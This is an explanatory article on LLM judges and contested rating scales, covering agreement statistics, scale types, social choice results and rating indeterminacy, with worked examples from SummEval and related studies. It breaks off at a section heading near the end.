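# LLM judges and contested rating scales: whether scores can be reliable when raters do not share a scale

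## What is an LLM judge, and what does it mean to share a rating scale?

An LLM judge is a large language model used to rate or compare texts, most often the outputs of other AI systems. Researchers adopted the method because human raters are slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, such as counting the words a text shares with a reference answer, work poorly on open-ended writing. Developers use judges to score benchmark answers, label data, and provide feedback during another model's training. They also use judges in safety tests such as Petri, an open-source set of alignment tests that Anthropic launched in October 2025. In Petri, one model plays out scenarios with the model under test, and a separate judge model scores the transcripts for misaligned behaviour. Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

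### From prompt to score

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give an example from SummEval, a benchmark of machine-written news summaries with human ratings. The article reports that Manchester City want to sign Evangelos Patoulidis, a 14-year-old at the Belgian club Anderlecht. The summary doesn't mention Manchester City. It describes Patoulidis as one of the best players to emerge from Anderlecht's youth side, mentions interest from Arsenal and Barcelona, says he turned down Barcelona's academy, and ends with the sentence "The 14-year-old has attracted interest from Barcelona to Barcelona."

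The summary is the item, the thing to be rated. The judge receives it and the article in a prompt. Haldar and Hockenmaier's prompt for relevance contains an instruction to rate the summary on one metric. It also includes a criterion (only important information from the source, with a penalty for redundancy) and three steps: read both texts, assess coverage of the key points, and score from 1 to 5. The prompt ends with a blank for the score only. Separate prompts cover coherence, factual consistency with the article, and fluency. The benchmark's human scores for this summary are 3 for relevance, 3 for coherence, 4 for fluency and 5 for consistency.

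A judge can give a score without writing out a number. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, averages the digits 1 to 5, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it, so a model that puts 60% on 3 and 40% on 4 gives a score of 3.4.

The criterion and steps in the relevance prompt form a thin rubric. A rubric is a written account of what counts, and a fuller one also describes what earns each rating. This one has no such descriptions, so it doesn't distinguish a 3 from a 4. The omission matters because a rating scale consists of the permitted ratings and what each is supposed to mean. Two raters share a scale when a 3 from one means the same as a 3 from the other, and putting "1–5" in both prompts is not enough to ensure that.

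Scores with the same name often don't even share a numerical range. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) compared how three studies asked LLM judges to rate fluency, a criterion from the SummEval benchmark. The scales ran from 1 to 3, 1 to 5, 1 to 10 and 1 to 100. One study gave no definition of fluency, and another labelled the lowest rating "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. SummEval's own annotators had rated five summaries side by side.

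Everything so far has been about single-item rating, also called pointwise scoring. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a short template for each. In the single-item template, the judge is told to give one whole number from 1 to 10 for "helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity", with no guidance on how to weigh an answer that is clear and wrong. Raters comparing two answers don't have to agree on what a 7 means. But their choice doesn't show whether the better answer is good, so *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of judges that grade mathematical solutions, treats pointwise scoring as the format for work that needs absolute judgements, such as grading against a rubric or giving students feedback.

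### Reliability, validity and the gold label

Relevance is a construct, meaning a property that a rating should measure but that nobody can observe directly. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) borrow from the social sciences an account of how to turn a construct into scores. The process starts with everything people might mean by the word, narrows that to one definition, and turns the definition into a scoring procedure (here, the judge and its prompt), which produces the scores. Validity is how well the scores measure the construct as defined, and systematic error reduces it. Reliability is how closely repeated or parallel ratings of the same item agree, and random error reduces it.

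A judge can be reliable without being valid. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges with small edits to a text, some that left the construct alone and some that changed it. A valid judge should keep its verdict after the first kind and change it after the second. When set to be steady under harmless edits, the judges scored 0.945 for steadiness, which would easily pass a test of consistency alone, but only 0.319 for responding to edits that mattered.

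Evaluators therefore check the judge against human ratings. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The evaluator collects several human ratings for each item and combines them, usually by majority vote, mean or median, into a single gold label that counts as the correct rating. The evaluator then measures how closely the judge's ratings match the gold labels. If the match is good enough, the evaluator uses the judge to rate items that no person has rated.

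How well a judge agrees with people depends on which people do the rating. SummEval has ratings of the same 1,600 summaries from three experts and five crowdworkers, who all worked from the same instructions. Narayanan scored the summaries with one judge, and its scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the gap, because the crowdworkers agreed with one another well. For coherence, the reliability of their average was 0.83, against 0.79 for the experts. The crowdworkers' ratings varied with the source article and hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary. Each group produced a consistent gold label, but the two labels were almost unrelated. The cause is unclear because the experts, unlike the crowdworkers, also had a second round in which they could see each other's scores.

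Without gold labels, a reliability coefficient may not measure the judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists and computed KR-20, a standard coefficient for how consistently the points on a checklist rank the answers. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts on the same answers. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, changing how much the answers varied in quality moved the coefficient anywhere from 0.01 to 0.68, so a value of 0.52 mostly reflects the answers rather than the judge's reliability.

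### What the agreement statistics measure

"How closely the ratings match" can mean several things. Suppose two raters score four summaries for relevance.

| Summary | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Patoulidis | 3 | 4 |
| Second | 1 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 3 |
| Fourth | 4 | 5 |

Exact agreement is the share of items on which the two ratings are identical, which here is zero. Correlation measures whether the ratings rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Here it is 1, because B's rating is always A's plus one. (Pearson's correlation measures how closely the ratings follow a straight line; Spearman's and Kendall's use only rank order.) The raters are interchangeable if the scores serve to rank summaries, but not if a summary needs a 4 to pass, because A then passes one summary and B passes two.

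Real judges behave like this. Zhu's judge correlated at 0.92 with the gold totals, yet it gave answers credit for 10.4% of the checklist points they lacked and denied them credit for only 0.1% of the points they had made. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of correlation in *Judge's Verdict* and give 54 models a second test, based on Cohen's kappa. Nine of the 36 models that had correlated at 0.80 or better with human scores failed it.

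Cohen's kappa measures exact agreement, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The correction can be large. Haldar and Hockenmaier give the example of two raters who both use the same one of two labels 95% of the time. They would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. For the four summaries, the raters would agree by chance on about 19% of items but agree on none, so kappa is −0.23.

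Unweighted kappa treats a 3 against a 4 as just as large a disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Krippendorff's alpha lets the analyst decide how much each kind of mismatch should count. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. For the two raters in the table, who never gave the same score, alpha is −0.12 if every mismatch counts the same and 0.71 if mismatches count by the square of their size.

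Published agreement figures are therefore hard to compare without knowing which statistic they use. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of paired chatbot conversations, Haldar and Hockenmaier measured agreement between human raters at 0.827 by plain accuracy and 0.478 by alpha. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for German legal reasoning, reports several statistics together for this reason, including the average size of the gap in grade points and kappa for the pass/fail decision alone.

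A high alpha among judges does not show that the scale works. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models rate social media comments on a hate speech questionnaire. The models reached an alpha of 0.758 on the item about violence. But the estimated points at which they moved from one response to the next were out of order, so the five responses did not work as five rising levels.

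### Five reasons why ratings of one item differ

Suppose one judge gives the Patoulidis summary a 2 for relevance and another gives it a 3. There are at least five possible explanations for the difference, and we can't tell from the two scores alone which applies.

The judges may differ in severity, meaning how good the work must be before a rater gives it a higher rating. Both detect the missing Manchester City and the doubled Barcelona and weigh these faults equally, but one requires a better summary for a 3. That judge will then score other summaries about a point lower too, and adding a constant to its scores would reconcile the two. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found wide differences in severity among essay-scoring judges whose correlations with human marks were nearly the same. A later section covers the size and effects of these differences.

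Two judges may also use different amounts of the range. Suppose one spreads its ratings from 1 to 5 while the other keeps to 3 and 4. The weak Patoulidis summary gets a 2 from the first and a 3 from the second, but an excellent summary would get a 5 from the first and a 4 from the second, so the first judge is harsher on the weak summary and more generous to the excellent one. Adding a constant to one judge's scores would not correct this; one would have to stretch one set of scores to fit the other. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which LLM judges bunched their scores towards the middle of the scale.

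A deeper difference arises when judges have different ideas of the construct. The relevance prompt allows this because its criterion is about including only important information, while one of its steps is about covering the key points. A judge that goes by coverage will score the summary much lower for leaving out the news in the story, while one that goes by the criterion will find mostly important facts and one repetition. If a summary instead had the transfer news and a lot of padding, the coverage judge would probably give it the higher score of the two. Shifting or stretching the scores cannot resolve a disagreement about how the summaries rank.

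Human experts do this too. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, gave three trained examiners the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar examination, with the same official grading regulation and model answers. The examiners agreed well on two of the three questions, with an alpha of 0.75. On the third, alpha was −0.34. Some candidates had reached the right conclusion on that question without citing the decisive section of the code, and the regulation has no rule for that omission. One examiner gave such answers 1 or 2 out of 10, and the other two gave them 6 to 8. The first examiner does not seem to be merely strict, since all three agreed closely on the other two questions.

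The difference can also lie within a single rater. A judge might find both a 2 and a 3 reasonable for the Patoulidis summary, because nobody has specified whether the reader wants the day's transfer news or a portrait of the player. Guerdan and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy, and they trace it to missing context and to incomplete definitions of the property being rated. Two judges with the same view of the summary, that 2 and 3 are both fair, may still return different numbers if each has to pick one. (Collecting the whole response set, every rating that the rater considers reasonable, would show that they agree.)

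The last kind of error is random. The same judge with the same prompt may return a 2 on one run and a 3 on the next, since language models normally sample their output with some randomness. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three models three times each on MT-Bench, and the most consistent, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Averaging over repeated runs reduces random error, but it does not correct for severity or a different idea of relevance. Sunkavalli found that averaging made a judge's scores more stable without bringing them up to human accuracy. Random error also does not look like the main reason why judges differ from one another. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the spread between three judges scoring the same output was two to four times the spread of one judge over ten runs.

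These causes are hard to tell apart in real data. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had several language models score the same texts, then split the variation in the scores into parts. On average, differences between the texts accounted for only 34.4% of the variation. The rest was partly systematic difference between models, which is roughly severity, and partly a remainder that combines random error with each model's own reading of particular texts.

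Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found the same unexplained remainder with human raters. They analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an AI system's medical answer met a given criterion, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They use the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms for three kinds of noise. Level noise comes from a rater's general leniency, pattern noise from a rater's particular response to individual cases, and occasion noise from variation within the same rater. Level noise was small, as the physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variance, while the criterion accounted for 15.8%. They attribute the other 81.8% to pattern and occasion noise, but their model has no separate term for the individual case, so this share must also include real differences in quality between the answers. Each physician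 also rated a case only once, so it is impossible to tell from the data whether a physician understood the criterion differently or would have answered differently on another day.

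## Why might rating be ill-posed when raters use different scales?

A question is ill-posed if its instructions and data do not determine a single answer. "How relevant is this summary, from 1 to 5?" may be ill-posed because a prompt like the one for the Patoulidis summary does not define the difference between a 3 and a 4.

People who call rating ill-posed may mean that an item has no single correct rating because several are reasonable, that a correct rating exists but nobody can recover it from the judges' scores, or that scores from different raters are not comparable, so their average has no fixed meaning. The third problem can arise without the other two. Even if every item had a true quality and every judge applied its own scale with perfect consistency, the average would still depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers for each scale.

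### A relabelling that changes the winner

Suppose two judges rate two answers.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Judge 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 3 | 2.5 |

Answer A wins. But suppose judge 2 never scores above 3, and gives a 3 to work that judge 1 would give a 5. To put the judges on the same scale, the evaluator changes judge 2's 3 for B to a 5. Judge 2's opinion of each answer hasn't changed, but B now averages 3.5 and A averages 3, so B wins.

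To choose between these results, the evaluator has to know what a 3 from judge 2 means on judge 1's scale. Neither the prompt nor the scores contain that information. Judge 2 never goes above 3, but that could be because it is harsh or because it has seen only mediocre work.

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that more comparisons of the same kind only narrow the confidence interval around a biased estimate. They consider it a measurement failure if a model drops in the ranking because the evaluator replaced a lenient judge with a strict one.

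### Ordinal and interval scales

Psychologists have long asked which relabellings are harmless. In the 1930s a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether anyone could measure human sensation, and its members disagreed about as much at the end as at the start. Stevens (1946) replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that measurement is the assignment of numerals to things by rule, and that different rules produce different kinds of scale. The kinds differ in how far one can change the numbers without losing anything the scale was meant to record.

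On an ordinal scale, such as Stevens's example of mineral hardness, only the order of the numbers matters. Any relabelling that keeps the order is acceptable, so 1, 2, 3 could become 1, 2, 50. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences between numbers also represent equal differences in the thing measured. The only acceptable relabellings then have the form *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive, such as the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

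Averaging ratings assumes that the intervals on the scale are equal. Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, compare the pairs (3, 5) and (1, 8), whose means are 4 and 4.5. If 3 becomes 4 and 5 becomes 7, while 1 and 8 stay the same, the four numbers keep their order but the means become 5.5 and 4.5, so the first pair now has the higher mean. The median of an odd number of ratings avoids this problem, provided that all the raters share the scale and the same relabelling applies to all of them.

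Stevens thought averages of ordinal scores were wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal, but he allowed a "pragmatic sanction" for them because they often lead to useful results. That is a reasonable defence of a leaderboard on which one model is far ahead, but a weaker one when two models are a tenth of a point apart.

*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) suggests that LLM judges don't score on an interval scale. If they did, changing the permitted range from 0–5 to 0–100 would be like changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the scores would match after conversion. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate the same answers on thirteen ranges, with the criteria unchanged, and converted every score to a percentage of the range. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the average was 97.4 on the 0–5 range, 93.3 on 0–100, and 89.9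 on a deliberately odd range from 0.74 to 1.48. Across all benchmarks and ranges, 14.2% of ratings differed by more than ten points from the same answer's rating on 0–5.

The odd range shifted 28.8% of the Arena-Hard ratings by more than ten points in one experiment and 13.8% in another. Some of that movement is probably random error, but the effect on the averages is large enough to matter when comparing scores from different studies.

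### Why equal intervals are not enough

The relabelling trick works even if every judge uses an interval scale. The change to judge 2's scores, from 2 and 3 to 2 and 5, follows the formula 3*x* − 4, which is an acceptable relabelling of an interval scale. Judge 2's steps can be even and still be three times as large as judge 1's. Averaging requires a common unit, so that one point from judge 1 is worth the same as one point from judge 2.

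Economists and philosophers have long faced the same problem when comparing people's welfare. Suppose a policy makes one person better off by 2 on her own scale and another worse off by 1 on his. Whether the policy does more good than harm depends on how their units compare. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual preferences or judgements into a collective one, handle this by asking what people's scales have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists the main possibilities, each defined by which relabellings of the scales leave the information unchanged. For judges, the possibilities are as follows.

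| What the judges' scales have in common | Harmless relabellings | What an evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any that keeps each judge's order, different for each judge | Use each judge's own ranking |
| A pass line | The same, provided the line stays where it is | Count how many judges fail an item |
| One ordinal scale | Any that keeps the order, the same for all judges | Compare medians or lowest scores |
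| A unit | One multiplier for all judges, but a separate constant for each | Compare averages if every judge rates every item |
| A unit and a zero | One multiplier and one constant for all judges | Compare averages even if judges rate different items |

When every judge rates every item, differences in severity do less harm than differences in unit. A judge that scores everything one point lower reduces every item's average by the same amount, without changing their order. Severity matters more when different judges rate different items, or when an item must reach a fixed score to pass.

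It is harder to say where a common unit could come from. The game theorists Luce and Raiffa complained in 1957 that there seems to be no "outside thing" that two people could both measure to compare their units of utility. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, take up that phrase and count two people's utilities as comparable if the same outside change, such as one more unit of some good, always adds the same amount to both. For judges, that change might be removing one factual error, if it raised every judge's score by one point whatever the text.

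Even so, more than one unit may fit the same preferences, and Caradonna and Raines show that totals in different units generally rank the options differently. A common choice is to rescale each judge's scores to run from 0 to 1. In the example, each judge then gives 1 to its favourite and 0 to the other, so A and B tie. The same two opinions therefore make A the winner, B the winner, or neither, depending on the unit.

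The parallel with welfare is closest when raters want different things from a text. It is looser when they are estimating the same fact, such as whether a proof is correct, because then a disagreement means that at least one of them is wrong. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) criticises the usual ways of training models on human feedback for assuming that raters are always estimating the same fact. These methods treat the people who compare answers as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one truth. If people really disagree about what a good answer is, training becomes a way of combining their preferences, which requires choices about how to combine them.

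### What rankings can settle

One response is to discard the scores and keep only each judge's ranking. This works well for a single judge. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) proves that relabelling a judge's scores without changing their order cannot change which answer scores highest, so a developer who uses one judge to pick the best of several answers does not need a common scale. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) takes this approach. The models' scores had different averages and spreads from the experts' scores, so the study compared only how the models and experts ranked the applications.

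Scores from several judges are harder to combine. Marichal and Mesiar prove that if each rater's ordinal scale can be relabelled separately, almost no rule for combining scores gives comparisons that stay the same after relabelling. Among rules that return the shared score when all raters agree, the only ones that do this for ratings between the two ends of the scale copy one chosen rater.

The ranking by median can also reverse when judges use the scale differently. If a third judge gives A a 3 and B a 1, A's median is 3 and B's is 2. If judge 1 then gives A and B 5 and 4 instead of 4 and 2, and judge 3 gives them 2 and 1 instead of 3 and 1, each judge still has the same preference, but A's median is 2 and B's is 3.

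A majority vote would avoid this problem, since two of the three judges prefer A under any relabelling. But with three or more items, majority preferences can form a cycle. If one judge ranks the items A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. When there are at least three items and the judges' scales have nothing in common, no rule can turn every possible set of scores into a complete and consistent ranking while meeting three conditions: it ranks A above B whenever all the judges do, it compares A with B using only their scores, and it doesn't just follow one judge. Amartya Sen later showed that the result still holds if each judge has its own interval scale. If the judges share a common unit, adding up their scores produces such a ranking and meets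 all three conditions.

Evaluators can also avoid the impossibility result by dropping one of its conditions. The Borda count, for example, gives an item points for each item it beats in a rater's ranking, so the order of A and B can depend on which other items are included. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes a common scale unnecessary. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) defends a broad reading of the claim that social choice needs comparisons between people, but accepts that the claim is false on a narrow reading.

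Different ranking rules can give very different results. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *VOTE'N'RANK*, applied several voting rules to GLUE, a benchmark that combines scores from a set of language tasks, treating each task as a voter. The human baseline rose by up to 13 places among 30 entries when they replaced the average with another rule. Using rankings removed the need to put different tasks on one scale, but it still required choosing a rule.

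### A proof that scores can beat rankings

Wang and Shah (2018) proved in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that scores can carry information beyond the order in which each rater ranks items, even without assumptions about how raters use the scale. Many researchers have concluded that, without such assumptions, only the order carries information.

In their simplest case, two reviewers are each randomly assigned one of two papers. Each paper has a true value, which the reviewer turns into a score by their own rule. The rule can be anything, as long as that reviewer would give a better paper a higher score. The evaluator sees one score for each paper and has to say which paper is better. An adversary who wants the evaluator to fail may even choose the rules. Rankings don't help because each reviewer has ranked only one paper, so an evaluator who relies on them can only guess and will be right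 half the time.

Picking the paper with the higher score may do no better than guessing. If the true values lie between 0 and 1 and reviewer 2 adds 1 to every score, this rule always picks reviewer 2's paper, which is the better one only half the time. No other fixed rule is guaranteed to beat guessing either, because it must sometimes pick the paper with the lower score. The adversary can then choose two reviewers who would give any paper the same score, and whose scores trigger that mistake.

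Wang and Shah pick the paper with the higher score more than half the time, and more often when the gap between the scores is larger. The probability of picking it is (1 + *w*)/2, where *w* is between 0 and 1 and grows with the gap. One choice is *w* = gap/(1 + gap). Suppose paper A is worth 0.6 and paper B 0.5, and reviewer 2 again adds 1.

| Assignment | A's score | B's score | Gap | Chance of picking A |
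|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 has A, reviewer 2 has B | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 26.3% |
| Reviewer 2 has A, reviewer 1 has B | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 76.2% |

Each assignment is equally likely, so the evaluator picks the better paper 51.3% of the time.

The advantage comes from the difference between the two gaps. The gap is 1.1 when the generous reviewer has the better paper, because the reviewer's bias adds to the difference in quality, and 0.9 when the generous reviewer has the worse paper, because the difference in quality offsets part of the bias. The evaluator doesn't know which case applies, but it favors the higher-scored paper more strongly when the gap is larger, which is when that paper is better.

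This works for any pair of reviewers. The difference between A's score and B's score, summed over the two assignments, equals the amount by which reviewer 1 would score A above B plus the amount by which reviewer 2 would. Both amounts are positive because A is better. So either A gets the higher score under both assignments, or the gap in A's favour under one assignment is larger than the gap in B's favour under the other. Either way, the probability of success is above one half.

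The evaluator's accuracy may be only just above 50%. If reviewer 2 adds 10 instead of 1, the gaps are 9.9 and 10.1, and the evaluator is right 50.04% of the time. In a simulation with random paper values and one reviewer who added 1, the best version of the randomised rule cut the error rate by about 9%, from 50% to roughly 45.5%. The rule also loses accuracy when the reviewers are unbiased. With honest scores of 0.6 and 0.5, it is right only 54.5% of the time, while the obvious method is always right.

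Even with more reviewers, comparing mean or median scores can be no better than a coin toss. Wang and Shah construct biases that produce this result for any even number of reviewers, with half assigned to each paper. Their own rule still does better than chance if the evaluator applies it to pairs of reviewers and takes a majority vote of the results.

The theorem depends on conditions that LLM judges may not meet. The assignment has to be random. If the generous reviewer always had the worse paper, as in the first row of the table, the rule would be right only 26.3% of the time. Wang and Shah also note that on a scale with a limited number of levels, ties can eliminate the advantage.

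A more serious limit is that the theorem assumes every reviewer's scores rise with the same true value. Two such reviewers who read the same two papers would always agree on their order, apart from random error. Judges 1 and 2 in the earlier example disagree on the order of A and B. If that is because they have different ideas of what makes an answer good, the theorem doesn't apply to them. Wang and Shah show that scores contain some information that rankings lack, but they don't show that an evaluator can safely average the scores.

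### Stipulating a scale

A more practical reply is that raters only have to follow the same rule, even if they disagree about what relevance is. For Stevens, assigning numbers by a consistent set of rules is enough for some kind of measurement, though that leaves open which kind.

An evaluator could list five facts from the article about Patoulidis and give a summary one point for each fact it includes. A judge that gives more weight to brevity can still count the facts. A score of 3 then means three facts, whichever judge gives it, and if two judges differ, someone can check which one miscounted. The points are also equal units, at least as counts of facts.

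Some evidence suggests that LLM judges can work this way. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) cites several studies in which models' scores aligned well with people's on structured tasks with explicit criteria, such as short-answer questions and reading comprehension. Such agreement shows that models and people can apply the same rule, but the rule could still be a bad one.

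Examples of marked work may be a poor substitute for a rule. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), models marked physics essays too harshly until they received sample essays to anchor the scale, which brought their marks much closer to the human range. But the correlation between the human ranking of the essays and the ranking from the models' combined marks was only 0.034 (confidence interval −0.22 to 0.28). A weak relationship is possible given the wide interval, but there is no sign that the examples helped the models tell which essays were better. Calibration after the fact has the same limit. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) tested 17 ways of adjusting judges' scores and found that they generally corrected the scale and spread, but not the ranking of the items.

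When an evaluator stipulates what a rating scale means, the scores measure only that stipulated meaning. Under the five-fact rule, a bloated summary with all five facts scores higher than a concise one with four. Someone who thinks relevance includes leaving out unnecessary detail can accept both scores as correct under the rule and still think the concise summary is better.

The evaluator also has to decide whose idea of relevance to write down, and a more capable judge doesn't make that easier. In the comparison of SummEval's experts and crowdworkers, Narayanan found that a judge 64 times larger still did not match the crowdworkers' ratings. The three experts predicted those ratings no better than the judge.

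## What is lost when a rater must choose one rating?

A rater who must answer Yes or No may find both answers reasonable. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of deciding whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American rater may read "Cheesehead" as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team and answer No. A Dutch rater may know it as a slur from the Second World War and answer Yes. A rater who knows both meanings, but not who said this or why, has no good reason to prefer either answer.

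This is a case of ambiguity, because the item and the instructions don't give the rater enough information to choose one interpretation. Rating indeterminacy can also come from vagueness, where the meaning is clear but the boundary isn't. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) illustrates the difference with "harmful", which could refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and "tall", which has one meaning but no exact height at which it starts to apply. Some words are both ambiguous and vague. A rater who decides that "harmful" means emotional harm still has to decide how much distress counts. The relevance prompt for the Patoulidis summary also has both problems.

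More context would help with the Cheesehead sentence, and a sharper definition would help with "tall". But evaluators can rarely remove all the indeterminacy this way. They also can't just delete the difficult items, because they still need to judge harm, which many people regard as inherently subjective.

A forced-choice prompt tells the rater to select the one option that fits best, while a response-set prompt tells the rater to select every option that could reasonably apply. The two formats give the same information only if each rater finds just one option reasonable.

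### Two groups with the same votes

Suppose two large groups of people answer the Cheesehead question. In the first group, half accept only Yes and half accept only No. In the second, 30% accept both answers and choose at random when they have to pick one.

| | Divided group | Flexible group |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only Yes | 50% | 35% |
| Accept only No | 50% | 35% |
| Accept both | 0% | 30% |
| Choose Yes when forced | 50% | 50% |
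| Accept Yes | 50% | 65% |

Suppose a platform blocks a comment if at least 60% of people consider "derogatory" a reasonable description of it. The platform should block the comment if its users resemble the flexible group and allow it if they resemble the divided group. Forced choice gives a 50/50 split in both cases, so the platform can't tell which group its users resemble.

Many groups besides these two could produce the same split. "Yes" could be acceptable to anywhere from 50% of people, if nobody accepts both answers, to 100%, if everybody accepts both and flips a coin to choose.

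To narrow this down, the platform needs to know how many of the people who chose No would also have accepted Yes. If *p* is the share who choose Yes and *β* is the probability that someone who chose No also accepts Yes, then the share who accept Yes is *p* + *β*(1 − *p*). In the flexible group, 50% choose No, and 15% of the whole group choose No but accept both answers, so *β* is 0.15/0.5 = 0.3 and the share who accept Yes is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65. The correction matters most when few people choose Yes. With the same *β*, if 10% of people call an item derogatory, 37% would accept that label, but if 90% call it derogatory, the share rises only to 93%.

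The platform also has to decide which label the cut-off applies to. In the flexible group, 65% accept No as well, so the platform would allow this comment if its rule were to allow any comment that 60% of people think can reasonably be called harmless. Response sets let the platform choose who gets the benefit of the doubt, whereas under forced choice that depends on which answer people who accept both tend to pick.

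### Why more votes don't help

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) represent forced choice as a matrix in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of their paper on rating indeterminacy. Each column is a response set, each row is an option, and each entry is the probability that a rater with that response set picks that option. The matrix for the two groups is as follows.

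| | Accepts only Yes | Accepts only No | Accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks Yes | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Picks No | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Multiplying the matrix by the share of raters with each response set gives each option's share of the votes. For Yes in the flexible group, that is 1 × 0.35 + 0 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.50. Replacing both 0.5s in the matrix with 1 gives the share of raters who accept each option, because someone who accepts both answers counts towards each. For Yes, that share is 0.65.

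Guerdan and colleagues prove that an evaluator can work out the response sets from the votes if and only if the task is fully specified, meaning that there are only as many possible response sets as options. They assume that raters make no careless errors, that each option on its own is a possible response set, and that raters with the same response set for an item choose from it with the same probabilities.

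The reason is that the third column of the matrix is the average of the first two. The evaluator can replace any number of raters who accept both answers with half as many who accept only Yes and half as many who accept only No, and the vote totals stay the same. This substitution turns the flexible group into the divided one. It also works with more options, because the column for a response set with several members is still a weighted average of the columns for its members. It would work even if the evaluator collected a million votes and knew exactly how raters break ties. A fully specified task has no columns for sets with several members, and the share of votes for each option is the share of raters who hold it.

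One way to specify the Cheesehead task fully is to add a Maybe option and tell raters always to use it when they find both Yes and No reasonable. The divided group would then split 50/50 between Yes and No, with no Maybes, and the flexible group would give 35% Yes, 35% No and 30% Maybe. The instruction is essential because the votes become hard to interpret again if some raters who accept both answers still pick Yes, or if some use Maybe to mean that they weren't paying attention.

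Adding options quickly becomes impractical on a longer scale. A scale from 1 to 5 has 31 possible response sets, or 15 if the ratings a person finds reasonable are always adjacent. A rule for breaking ties can be enough for a particular decision. If raters were told to answer Yes whenever Yes is reasonable, 65% of the flexible group would answer Yes. That is the figure the platform needs, though it still wouldn't know how many of those raters also accept No.

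### Four ways to combine ratings

An evaluator can combine forced choices or response sets into either a single verdict or a set of percentages. Guerdan and colleagues call the four resulting methods hard, soft, hard response set and soft response set aggregation. In the table, the hard response set includes every option that at least 60% of raters accept.

| Method | Result for an item | Divided group | Flexible group |
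|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | The most common choice | Tie | Tie |
| Soft | Share who choose each option | Yes 50%, No 50% | Yes 50%, No 50% |
| Hard response set | Options that enough raters accept | Neither | Yes and No |
| Soft response set | Share who accept each option | Yes 50%, No 50% | Yes 65%, No 65% |

Hard aggregation produces the usual gold label, and exact agreement, Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha normally compare a judge with this label. Soft aggregation preserves more information, since it distinguishes a 51% majority from a unanimous vote. Using the distribution of the judge's own scores also seems to help. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that a judge's mean score, weighted by the probability it gives each score, consistently worked better than its single most likely score.

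But soft aggregation can't distinguish the two groups, because it still summarizes forced choices. Similarly, when a judge puts 50% on Yes and 50% on No, its probabilities don't show whether it finds both answers acceptable or is unsure which one is right.

Response sets let the evaluator measure multi-label agreement, which compares how often people and the judge accept each option. Guerdan and colleagues recommend mean squared error, where the evaluator squares the difference for each option, adds the squares for each item and averages these sums over all items. If people accept Yes 65% of the time and the judge accepts it 50% of the time, Yes adds 0.15², or 0.0225, to that item's sum.

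### How the wrong judge can look perfect

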